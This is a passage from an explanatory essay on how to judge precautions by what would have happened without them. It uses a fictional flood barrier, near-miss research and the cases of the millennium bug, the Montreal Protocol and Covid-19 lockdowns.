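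Critics doubt that detecting harm requires these comparisons. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl had argued that it does, using an invented drug that cuts deaths among men by 28 percentage points in an experiment. Adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it shows that 21% of all the men would die with the drug but live without it, which the experiment alone could not reveal. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the added data also allow an ordinary comparison of death rates. The drug raises the death rate by 70 points among men who would have declined it and lowers the rate by 70 points among men who would have chosen it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, with such data, the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm to detect. This answers Mueller and Pearl's example, and the ordinary comparison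 has the advantage of identifying which men to leave untreated. The proof doesn't settle how much weight a detected harm should get.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that counting harms can lead a doctor in a circle. In their invented example, one in six untreated tuberculosis patients dies and the others keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the rest with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even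 though at least two-thirds of patients do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics.

The circle arises because the doctor counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud note that it can't arise when there are only two outcomes, such as life and death. Richens and colleagues measure the size of each harm, so the example doesn't apply directly to their definition. The example is still a good reason not to count cases. Counting cases is much like the mistake, which Parfit rejected, of doing whatever is most likely to turn out best.

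In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend preferences about what would have happened. They prove that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that forbids circular preferences, if we describe each result as both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The circularity appears when we leave out what would have happened otherwise.

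Koch and colleagues also answer an example from *Russian roulette*, in which a player must choose between a six-chamber revolver and a seven-chamber one, each holding one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is obviously better. But if a life saved by choosing it counts only half as much as a life saved by choosing the other, the six-chamber gun comes out ahead. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can demand cash bail or release people before trial, so that about 86% of arrestees would avoid rearrest with bail and 83% without it. A judge might still prefer release, because bail would cause some rearrests and prevent others, and the judge may give more weight to the ones it causes. This weighting is absurd for revolvers but defensible for bail decisions, so the example doesn't show that all such preferences are irrational.

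These preferences are consistent but not easy to apply, because data on each option separately can't generally show which people a measure would save and which it would hurt. Koch and colleagues explain that we can be sure of estimating a decision's value from such data only if we don't care how the two outcomes pair up in individual cases. When there are only two options, any preference that ignores this pairing ranks them just as some ordinary preference about actual results would. A council choosing between the cheaper barrier and nothing can therefore base its decision on the two flood rates and the costs, without knowing which dry towns the barrier saved.

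## How much one quiet outcome can teach

When a season ends without a flood, residents who doubted the danger count it against the barrier. Councillors who defend the barrier as a good bet reply that one season shows nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, settles most of this dispute. Under this rule, how much one season shows depends mainly on whether the town had a barrier.

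In the earlier case, half of the engineers put the chance of a flood at 9% a season and the other half put it at 1%, so the council's own estimate is 5%. The town then goes through a season without a barrier and stays dry. The chance of a dry season was 99% if the lower figure is right and 91% if the higher one is. The dry season was therefore about 1.09 times more probable under the lower figure than under the higher one, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. The odds were even, so they are now 1.09 to 1, and the probability that the lower figure is right has risen from 50% to about 52%.

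The residents are therefore right that a dry season without a barrier supports their view, but only very slightly. The council's estimate falls from 5% to about 4.8%, still well above the 2% at which the full barrier is worth its rent. Each further dry season multiplies the odds by the same 1.09, so the odds for the lower figure would reach ten to one after 28 in a row. After 24, the council's estimate would drop below 2% and the full barrier would no longer be worth hiring, though this would not count against an earlier decision to hire it.

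The council would learn much more from a flood. A flood is nine times as probable under the higher figure, so one flood would offset the evidence from about 26 dry seasons.

One dry season can also be strong evidence if someone made a confident enough forecast. If a forecaster put the chance of a flood at 90% and sceptics put it at 1%, a dry season would be almost ten times as probable on the sceptics' figure as on the forecaster's. As long as the town had done nothing to keep the water out, residents could fairly count that season as evidence against the forecaster.

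With a barrier, the dry streets are weaker evidence. The cheaper barrier lets one flood in five through, so the chance of damage is 1.8% a season if the higher figure is right and 0.2% if the lower one is. The likelihood ratio for a season without damage is about 1.016, and it would take 143 such seasons to reach odds of ten to one. With the full barrier, the councillors are right that the season shows nothing, because the streets stay dry whichever engineers are right. The ratio is exactly 1, and no number of dry seasons will change the odds.

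### Whether the precaution hides the threat

These figures assume that people look only at the streets. If high water leaves a mark on the barrier, the council can see each season whether the river rose above its old banks, and it learns as much as it would have without a barrier.

| | Quiet seasons needed for odds of ten to one, seeing only damage | Quiet seasons needed, also seeing water marks |
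|---|---|---|
| **No barrier** | 28 | 28 |
| **Cheaper barrier** | 143 | 28 |
| **Full barrier** | No number is enough | 28 |

In the last column, a quiet season has neither a water mark nor damage. A season with a water mark would be as strong evidence as a flood, without the 100 million in damage.

Precautions differ greatly in how much of the threat people can still observe. If an email filter keeps the messages it blocks, anyone can check them later. An evacuation doesn't stop a hurricane or an eruption, so everyone finds out whether it came. In 1976, officials ordered a mass evacuation on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe because its volcano showed signs of unrest. No major eruption followed, and critics have long called the evacuation unnecessary.

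The people evacuated in 1976 would have been safe at home. But a later study used the warning signs to estimate how probable a major eruption had been. The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo (2018) writes in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* that this estimate indicates the danger justified the evacuation, despite the severe economic disruption. This defends the officials only if the estimate relies on what volcanologists could have known at the time.

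Deterrence often leaves no trace, because the attack it prevents never begins. If nobody breaks into a guarded warehouse for a year, the guards may have deterred burglars, or no burglar may have been interested. A year without a break-in is about equally likely either way.

Attempts that fail are easier to learn from. In 2006 the authorities broke up a plot to bring down as many as seven transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. Woo estimates that surveillance of a plotter's contacts has a 26% chance of exposing the plot if the attacker is acting alone, rising to 95% for a group of ten. Woo puts the 2006 plot's chance of success at about 8%, given the number of people involved and the possibility of technical failure, and considers this high enough to justify the limits on liquids that airports have imposed since. But justifying the limits also requires some estimate of what they cost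 and how much they reduce the risk.

If the limits have discouraged later plotters, there may be nothing to find. Woo does quote a rare piece of evidence about deterrence, a message from Osama bin Laden advising that a large operation against the United States should use "a number of brothers not to exceed ten." This suggests fear of exposure kept plots small, but it doesn't show how many larger plots people gave up.

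### Learning more from the same history

If the council can learn so little from each quiet season, it could wait for more of them or learn more from those it has had. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from events so rare that they may have seen only one, or none. An organisation can study an event in detail rather than record only whether it was a success or failure. It can also treat near misses and imagined variations on what happened as further experience.

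A near miss is an event that could have ended in harm but did not. In the river town, the water might rise to within a few inches of the top of the bank and then fall. Suppose near misses are always twice as common as floods. They would occur in 18% of seasons if the chance of a flood is 9%, and in 2% if it is 1%. A near miss is nine times as probable under the higher figure, so it is as informative as an actual flood, and the council should raise its estimate from 5% to 8.2%. Someone who recorded only that the streets stayed dry that season would have lowered the estimate to 4.8%.

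Seasons with neither a flood nor a close call also become more informative. Nine of them in a row, instead of 28, would be enough to give odds of ten to one for the lower figure. This assumes that close calls rise and fall with the risk of floods. If a sluice upstream holds the river just below the top of its banks in every wet year, close calls will be common however small the risk is.

Woo proposes a more systematic use of imagined variations. For each past event, an analyst asks what small change could have turned it into a disaster and how probable that change was. This produces a list of possible losses and their probabilities, which insurers can compare with estimates from their usual models.

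Superstorm Sandy reached Boston at low tide in October 2012. At high tide, it could have flooded up to 6% of the city. In 2004 Hurricane Ivan was heading straight for New Orleans, and at one stage forecasters gave it a 25% chance of hitting the city as an extreme storm. It turned away and came ashore in Alabama. Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans the next year. Woo argues that insurers could have anticipated those losses better by studying storms like Ivan than by reanalysing old wind speeds.

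The volcano on the island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995, for the first time since 1630, and destroyed the island's capital in 1997. One eruption in 365 years suggests an annual risk of about 0.3%. But a standard catalogue of eruptions left out three periods of unrest at the volcano, in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s. Woo treats these as possible failed eruptions and multiplies the frequency of unrest by the chance that unrest leads to an eruption. With three periods in about a century, and a one in three chance of eruption each time, the annual risk would be 1%, which is roughly Woo's figure.

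The river town could do the same by estimating how likely a flood was in each season. If those probabilities add up to 1.6 over twenty seasons, the estimated risk is about 8% a season, even though no flood occurred.

This helps the council decide about next season, but it doesn't answer the residents' complaint about last season. Woo imagines different weather, while the residents want to know what the same weather would have done without the barrier. If a storm had a 25% chance of hitting the valley but missed, the barrier prevented no damage from that storm.

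### When imagined histories follow their author's beliefs

The chance that Sandy would reach Boston at high tide is fairly easy to check, because tides are regular and the timing of storms doesn't depend on them. Other imagined histories are harder to check. In December 1994, Algerian hijackers planned to fly an airliner into the Eiffel Tower. French commandos stormed the plane after an informant revealed the plan. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more, which seems reasonable, but someone with more confidence in French intelligence could have said 2%.

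In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked specialists in world politics to judge claims that history had nearly gone another way. Those who believed most firmly in general laws of politics were more likely to reject scenarios in which events had come close to breaking those laws. Someone convinced that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace, for example, has a motive to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in war.

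Imagination can also mislead people in the other direction. When Tetlock and Lebow had specialists break down the possible violent endings of the missile crisis into more detailed scenarios, the specialists judged those endings more probable. But describing more ways a war could have started doesn't make war any likelier. The specialists may have noticed possibilities they had overlooked, or they may just have found the war easier to picture.

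This is a serious worry about Woo's method, because the method consists of describing how disasters could have happened. Woo also draws many examples from places where a disaster came later. Ivan looks like a warning because Katrina followed it. To judge how useful such warnings are, someone would have to apply the method to every storm that missed a city, including those that no disaster followed.

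The best protection is probably to take the probabilities from a source independent of the story, such as tide tables or forecasts issued at the time. The 25% for Ivan meets this standard, because forecasters gave it before anyone knew where the storm would go. A sceptic could also help by listing the small changes that would have made the season even safer. March and colleagues are cautious about their own methods. An organisation needs its members both to agree about what happened and to be right about it, and the methods guarantee neither. The members of a council might, for example, all accept a false story about the river.

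### Near misses that people take for successes

In November 1989, a Boeing 747 trying to land at Heathrow in thick fog cleared the roof of an airport hotel by twelve feet. People could conclude that landing in such fog is dangerous, or that the next plane will get through too because this one did. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin have studied which conclusion people draw. In an article on PreventionWeb, they distinguish near misses that make a system look vulnerable from those that make it look resilient, and note that people can often see the same event either way.

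Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed differently from both. Since only chance separated the lucky manager from the one who failed, this is a clear example of outcome bias, which means rating a decision by its result when the result gives no further evidence of the decision's quality.

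In one experiment on whether near misses affect what people do next, two groups saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

This may be reasonable because, as with the unprotected town, surviving a danger can be some evidence that the danger is small. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggested that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes such choices to base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the details of one case.

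Later studies by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin dealt with floods and hurricanes. According to a 2011 press release on Newswise, people who had been through a near miss chose less flood insurance than others, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters showed the same pattern as the general public, so knowing about probability does not seem enough to prevent it.

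People's response to a near miss also depends on how it is described. In another hurricane experiment, participants who learned of an earlier near miss with no harmful consequences took less protective action than those who weren't told of one. A near miss described with obvious signs of harm did not have this effect. A council that wants residents to learn from a close call might therefore show them how high the water came instead of announcing that the town escaped.

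Most of these experiments used imaginary situations, and the evidence from real ones is less clear. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019 while the hurricane was threatening them. It did not come ashore there, and the 255 who answered a second survey some months later reported less worry about flooding. But people would worry more with a hurricane approaching than months afterwards anyway. To show that the near miss made respondents complacent, the researchers would need to know how worried they had been before the hurricane formed.

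An experiment with real money did not find that near misses made people complacent. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, had 160 people trade insurance against the spin of a wheel. One of its 18 fields would cost an uninsured player 18 units, so the fair price of insurance was 1 unit. In a near miss, the wheel stopped on a field next to the losing one. When people stated what the insurance was worth to them, near misses made no significant difference. When they traded with one another in a market, buyers raised their bids by about a quarter of a unit after a near miss.

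This result doesn't refute Dillon and Tinsley. Everyone could see that the chance of losing was one in 18, so a near miss carried no information, and each person saw only about two near misses. The wheel also tended to stop just before the losing field, and an earlier experiment had found that people become more cautious after such stops. The result does suggest that near misses don't always make people complacent, and that people may resist complacency better when they can see the odds.

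Tinsley later wrote that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses from which the organisation could have learned. That is a good reason to record near misses, but an investigator who works backwards from disasters will never find the near misses that no disaster followed.

### Evidence that could settle a single case

Only strong evidence could show that the barrier stopped a flood last season. With a 5% chance of a flood, the odds were 19 to 1 against one. To make it more likely than not that the barrier stopped a flood, the evidence must be more than 19 times as likely if a flood was coming as if it wasn't. To reach 95% confidence, it must be 361 times as likely.

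A water mark could easily be that strong. Suppose a flood leaves a mark above the level of the old bank 95 times in 100, and something else, such as a prank, leaves one in only 1 of every 1,000 seasons without a flood. A mark is then 950 times as likely in a season with a flood as in one without, and finding one raises the chance that the barrier stopped a flood from 5% to about 98%. If there is no mark, the chance falls to about 0.3%, and the residents can be fairly sure they didn't need the barrier that season.

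The council would also have to know how high the water must rise to enter the streets, and that the barrier had not raised the water by confining it to the channel. A gauge far enough upstream to be unaffected by the barrier would avoid the second problem. For equipment, a direct test can serve the same purpose. Before 2000, for example, engineers set a computer's clock forward to see whether it would fail.

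Comparisons between places are less useful for judging a single case. *Should We Flee?* (Kaplan, 2026) compares American counties that received hurricane evacuation orders with similarly affected areas that did not evacuate. The evacuated counties had fewer deaths, but also lower incomes and employment into the second year after the storm. Officials need this kind of evidence before issuing the next order. A family that wants to know whether leaving saved them would learn more by checking how high the water rose in their home.

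The best evidence of deterrence would usually have to come from the people deterred, such as a letter in which an attacker says he dropped a particular plan because of guards. Even such a letter would not prove that the guards prevented harm, because the plan might have failed anyway.

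## Three cases: the millennium bug, the ozone layer and Covid-19 restrictions

The river town is fictional, so readers can accept its engineers' 5% figure without checking it. For a real precaution, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it, and that estimate may be nearly certain or not much better than a guess. The world spent heavily on repairing the millennium bug, replacing the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and restricting daily life during Covid-19. People still argue about the bug and the restrictions, but much less about the ozone layer, mainly because scientists can say with some confidence what would have happened to it without the replacements.

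### The countries that did little about the millennium bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often saved storage space by writing years with two digits. In 2000, a program that took "00" to mean 1900 might reject a valid credit card, charge a century of interest or stop running. Organisations spent years looking for such faults. When the date came, there were hundreds of reports of problems but no serious disruption.

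In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (February 2000), the US Senate's Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem put American spending at about $100 billion and judged it justified, because testimony in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced the committee that doing less would have been too dangerous. The committee was judging the spending by what its members knew beforehand, and they knew little. In February 1999, it had told colleagues that it couldn't predict what would happen on 1 January because "The data simply does not exist." That uncertainty may have been a good reason to make repairs, but it gave the committee little basis for deciding that spending half as much, $50 billion, would have been too little.

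Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted, and points to the countries that spent little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. In September 1999 the Senate committee was still worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Guenier's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Yet all these countries had about as little trouble as the United States.

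Italy, one of the countries that appear to have escaped harm from the millennium bug without taking precautions, did take some. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under the United Nations with World Bank money, argued that spending varied much less between countries after allowing for how many computers each had, using telephone lines as a rough measure. Martyn Thomas (2017) quotes some of the Center's figures in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*

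| | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per telephone line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| **Italy** | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| **Venezuela** | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy therefore spent about half as much per telephone line as the United States in 1999. But Italy did most of its work that year, while American organisations had started in the mid-1990s. If the Senate committee's $100 billion is right for the whole period, the United States spent about $580 per line. Unless Italy had spent a lot before 1999, the ratio was closer to six to one than two to one.

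Italy also got more for its money. In 1996, repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that automatic tools instead cut the price to a few cents. An Italian consultant told CBS News that Italy was doing in four months what the rest of the world had done in two years.

Late starters also knew where to look. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, explained in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000) that people had worried about lifts until about a year of testing showed they were fine. Countries that started later could skip them. Martyn Thomas describes an aluminium plant whose control system couldn't handle the 366th day of 1996. The plant shut down and some equipment was ruined, but staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard in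 time to override the same fault by hand.

Quiggin replies that if borrowing other people's work was good enough for Italy, Australia should have considered it too. That seems right for Australia on its own. But somebody had to do the work first, and Koskinen thought that the big banks would never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999. If Italy avoided serious failures by using work done elsewhere, that doesn't show that the countries that paid for the work wasted their money.

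Koskinen also said that poorer countries had less to go wrong, since many of their power and telephone systems weren't digital. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that if old software was the danger, countries with old machines should have suffered most. In *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, the US deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, conceded that Pentagon analysts may have assumed other countries did business as Americans did. This helps explain why their forecasts for Russia failed and is a reason to trust the forecasters less, but it doesn't imply that American repairs were pointless.

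A comparison within the United States may be fairer. A survey reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* found that in October 1999, more than half of the small businesses exposed to the bug planned to ignore it. That was as many as 1.5 million employers, more than in April. Most of them apparently came to no harm. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reported that neither the government's Small Business Administration nor the largest small-business organisation received any panicked calls on the first working day of the year.

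Small firms that had not prepared for the millennium bug used the same banks, electricity and software suppliers as firms that had. Their experience is good evidence that most small firms didn't need their own repairs, but it can't show whether the banks and suppliers needed theirs. There were probably more failures than anyone counted, because a firm that fixes a fault quietly has no reason to report it. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found many there.

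### What people could have known before 2000

Quiggin says the evidence against a large repair programme was decisive by mid-1999. Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, but nobody reported a critical failure that year. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000, even without further repairs, was also zero.

The absence of critical failures in 1999 was strong evidence that many weren't coming, but only weak evidence against one or two. If ten had been coming, each with an independent 35% chance of occurring in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would have been about 1%. If only two had been coming, it would have been 42%.

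The quiet autumn of 1999 was less informative about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and lifts, than about accounting programs. Accounting programs process future dates, so their faults appeared over several years. Gartner expected chip failures to come in a spike, and a quiet autumn couldn't rule out one at midnight on 31 December.

Testing the chips was more useful. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results had lowered that estimate to 0.001%. Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 billion or more, so the expected number of failures fell from at least 600 million to roughly 300,000. Even when a chip failed, it often just gave managers wrong information and didn't interrupt the service.

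That revision came too late to save much money, but some firms had learned more by testing their own equipment. Martyn Thomas cites the food company Kraft, which tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and about 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had a fault. Kraft considered every controller critical, so it was probably glad to find the three. The result also suggested that nearly all of a similar firm's equipment would be fine.

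The best evidence from before 1 January 2000 may be a survey of the University of Cambridge, reported in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999). The university's roughly 150 departments, institutes and colleges treated patients, flew aircraft, ran particle accelerators and fed students. In July 1998 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher there, had told the university there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser disruption, a 60% chance of trouble from business failures abroad, and a 20% chance of no measurable damage.

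Early in 1999, the departments sent in lists of their faulty systems. Anderson found none that would have seriously harmed the university if ignored until January 2000. Most only needed their date reset. If an electronic door lock failed, the university could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson published this on 11 December 1999, so his conclusion did not depend on hindsight.

Ross Anderson concluded that the average small business owner who was doing nothing about the bug was acting quite rationally. The survey supports this, but suppliers had already sent patches for expensive equipment, such as medical scanners, that would otherwise have failed. Anderson still worried about banks. At a bank where he had worked in the 1980s, a colleague noticed that the new accounting software would start to fail in 1999, first for 180-day deposits, then for 90-day ones, and finally for ordinary accounts.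 The bank later spent a great deal of money fixing it.

### Some repair and this much repair

Engineers found out what many systems would have done without repairs by setting the clocks forward. Martyn Thomas reports that when a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. When Chrysler did it at a car plant, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out.

Some systems that nobody had repaired did fail. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) mentions countries that ignored the British Meteorological Office's advice and had failures at the New Year. Thomas describes a program in nine British hospitals that miscalculated women's dates of birth from January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

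By the break-even rule, some of the large systems were clearly worth repairing. Britain's tax authority spent £30 million on the bug, and the UK Government estimated that a failure could have cost up to £300 million. If a failure would have cost that much, the repair was worth making if the chance of failure without it was above 10%. A tax system that gets dates wrong is much more likely than that to fail. The government was defending its own programme, but its figures would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

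Koskinen went further, saying that if work had stopped two years before the date, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but sceptics also make an exception for the most important systems. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin still argues that most organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared, except in critical systems that depended on exact timing.

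It is much harder to say whether the world needed to spend as much as it did. In January 2000 the research firm IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion. According to Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, the excess was made up of $40 to $50 billion on repairs, about $20 billion on contingency planning and $6.5 billion on extra staff for the New Year. The total is a little over a fifth of the $320 billion IDC thought the world had spent.

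Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, told Barton in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* that IDC was judging by countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. Like Guenier, Logan compared the spending to fire insurance, but the comparison doesn't show that the premium was reasonable. In *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*, the business professor Leon Kappelman answers that about a quarter of all computing projects deliver nothing. If so, the repairs were no more wasteful than other projects, but the overspending would still have been $70 billion.

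The true cost was probably lower than these totals. Koskinen said that many companies replaced old systems they would have scrapped within two or three years anyway. But some repairs caused damage. Thomas mentions a faulty fix that stopped the Pentagon processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and an Australian utility that ran out of money after a botched replacement left it unable to send accurate bills.

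If we judge the work on the millennium bug by what would have happened without it, repairing the computers of banks, tax offices and hospitals prevented real harm, while much of the checking in small firms prevented very little. Guenier, who defended the spending, agreed that the real risk had been failures in business systems, not planes falling from the sky.

Whether spending on the millennium bug was justified by what people knew beforehand depends on the year. In 1997 nobody knew which chips used dates, and it was worth paying to find out. By mid-1999, people who kept checking simple equipment were overreacting, though few of them would have been blamed for it. Stopping then could have saved only part of the money, since by IDC's figures the United States spent about $34 billion of its $134 billion in 1999. Most of the rest has to be judged by what people knew in 1998 or earlier, and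 that evidence is too limited to show whether the total was too large.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and then destroys more of it. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They later agreed to end it almost completely.

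In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?*, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol. Their model linked atmospheric chemistry to temperatures and winds, and they assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would grow by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed in the 2050s, and by 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers.

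Nobody can observe a world without the treaty, but the simulation of it draws on extensive evidence. Chemists have measured the reactions that destroy ozone in laboratories. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica each spring, and in 1987 research aircraft found that ozone there was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest. The treaty came too late to prevent all the damage, and the damage that did occur helps researchers estimate what would have happened without it.

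Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) stayed closer to the historical record in *Quantifying the Ozone and Ultraviolet Benefits Already Achieved by the Montreal Protocol*. They kept the weather that actually occurred and changed only the chemicals, which is like imagining the river town without its barrier but with the same rain. Without the protocol, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and the Arctic would have had a deep hole in 2011, when the winter there was unusually cold.

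The chemistry is more certain than the economics. Production doubles in about 23 years if it grows by 3% a year, but in about 70 if it grows by 1%. Without a treaty, more governments might have acted alone, as the United States did when it banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, or manufacturers might have found cheaper substitutes. The date of 2065 is therefore not very reliable. But the main CFCs stay in the air for decades, so even constant production would have kept raising chlorine levels for a long time.

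Some later estimates are less certain. *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink* (Paul Young and colleagues, 2021) estimated that, without the protocol, ultraviolet damage to plants would have left 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon in vegetation and soils by the end of this century, adding 0.5 to 1°C of warming. The estimate depends on assumptions about how plants worldwide would respond to far more ultraviolet light than they get now.

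The treaty also tested the theory that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone, because cutting production should have made no difference if the theory was wrong. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked around the end of the 1990s, and in 2016 *Emergence of Healing in the Antarctic Ozone Layer*, by Susan Solomon and colleagues, reported that the hole was starting to shrink. This makes ozone a bad example of exaggeration, which is how the critic cited it to Tabarrok.

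Signing the treaty was also a good decision given what was known at the time. In 1987 scientists still disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic hole, and the negotiators did not rely on the hole as evidence, but they had the basic chemistry and forecasts of future ozone losses. Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American officials expected the treaty to bring the United States benefits worth more than a hundred times its costs. It would have been worth signing even if they had overstated the benefits tenfold. If anything, the first version did too little. Halving production would have let chlorine go on building up, and governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992.

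### Covid-19 restrictions

The best-known estimate of what Covid-19 restrictions achieved comes from Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the Effects of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 and concluded that the measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths. These countries had recorded about 130,000 deaths by that date.

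Flaxman and colleagues used each day's deaths to estimate how many people had been infected earlier. They then estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, assuming that it changed only when a government introduced a measure. To estimate what would have happened without the measures, they kept this number at its starting value, so the modelled spread slowed only as fewer people were left to infect.

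The figure of 3.1 million therefore depends on the assumption that people would have carried on as normal while hundreds of thousands died. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that people would have changed their behaviour without being told to, and that the model would then overstate the deaths. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what an epidemic might do if everyone ignored it, but not of what would have happened if governments had advised caution without closing anything by law.

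In *The Effect of Interventions on COVID-19* (2020), Kristian Soltesz and colleagues criticised the study by Flaxman and colleagues, which had attributed most of the fall in infections to lockdowns. Infections also fell in Sweden, which had no lockdown. The study's model attributed that fall mainly to a ban on public events, although it estimated that such bans did very little in the other countries. Soltesz and colleagues reran the original code and showed that the data were not enough to separate the effects of measures introduced within days of one another. They did not doubt that the measures together had slowed the virus.

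Vincent Chin, John Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of model mattered even more. In *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent*, they applied a second Imperial College London model to the same countries. In this model, which used data on people's movements, lockdowns appeared to have little or no benefit because the reproduction number had usually fallen a long way before they began. The second model also fitted the data better. But people may have been staying at home partly because they expected a lockdown or because of earlier measures, so this result doesn't show that government action was useless.

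Comparing Sweden with countries that locked down leads to different conclusions depending on the country chosen. By the end of June 2020, Sweden's death rate from Covid-19 was about ten times Norway's but lower than Britain's, and both of those countries had locked down. Norway did so early, when it had few cases, while Britain waited until it had many. Sweden also banned large gatherings, moved older pupils to remote lessons and asked people to keep their distance, so it does not show what would have happened without any precautions.

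In *The Lockdown Effect* (2021), Benjamin Born, Alexander Dietrich and Gernot Müller sought a better comparison for Sweden than a single neighbour. They built a synthetic control from countries that had locked down and whose epidemics had started in a similar way. They estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced Swedish deaths in the first half of 2020 by about 38%, saving roughly 2,000 lives in a country of 10 million. That benefit is substantial, but far smaller than a comparison between lockdown and an epidemic that everyone ignored would suggest.

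Judging the economic damage done by restrictions also requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021) compared American businesses on either side of local borders where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal orders explained only 7 of those points. If most people stayed at home by choice, the orders saved fewer lives than their defenders suppose and did less economic damage than their critics suppose.

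In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on how British governments had made their decisions and found that they had done too little, too late. According to modelling it cited, starting the lockdown of 23 March 2020 a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000, or nearly half.

The figure matches an estimate by Edward Knock and colleagues (2021), also at Imperial, in *Key Epidemiological Drivers and Impact of Interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 Epidemic in England*. Their uncertainty range is about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. A week mattered so much because infections were growing fast. If they were doubling every three or four days, a lockdown a week earlier would have begun with about a quarter as many people infected.

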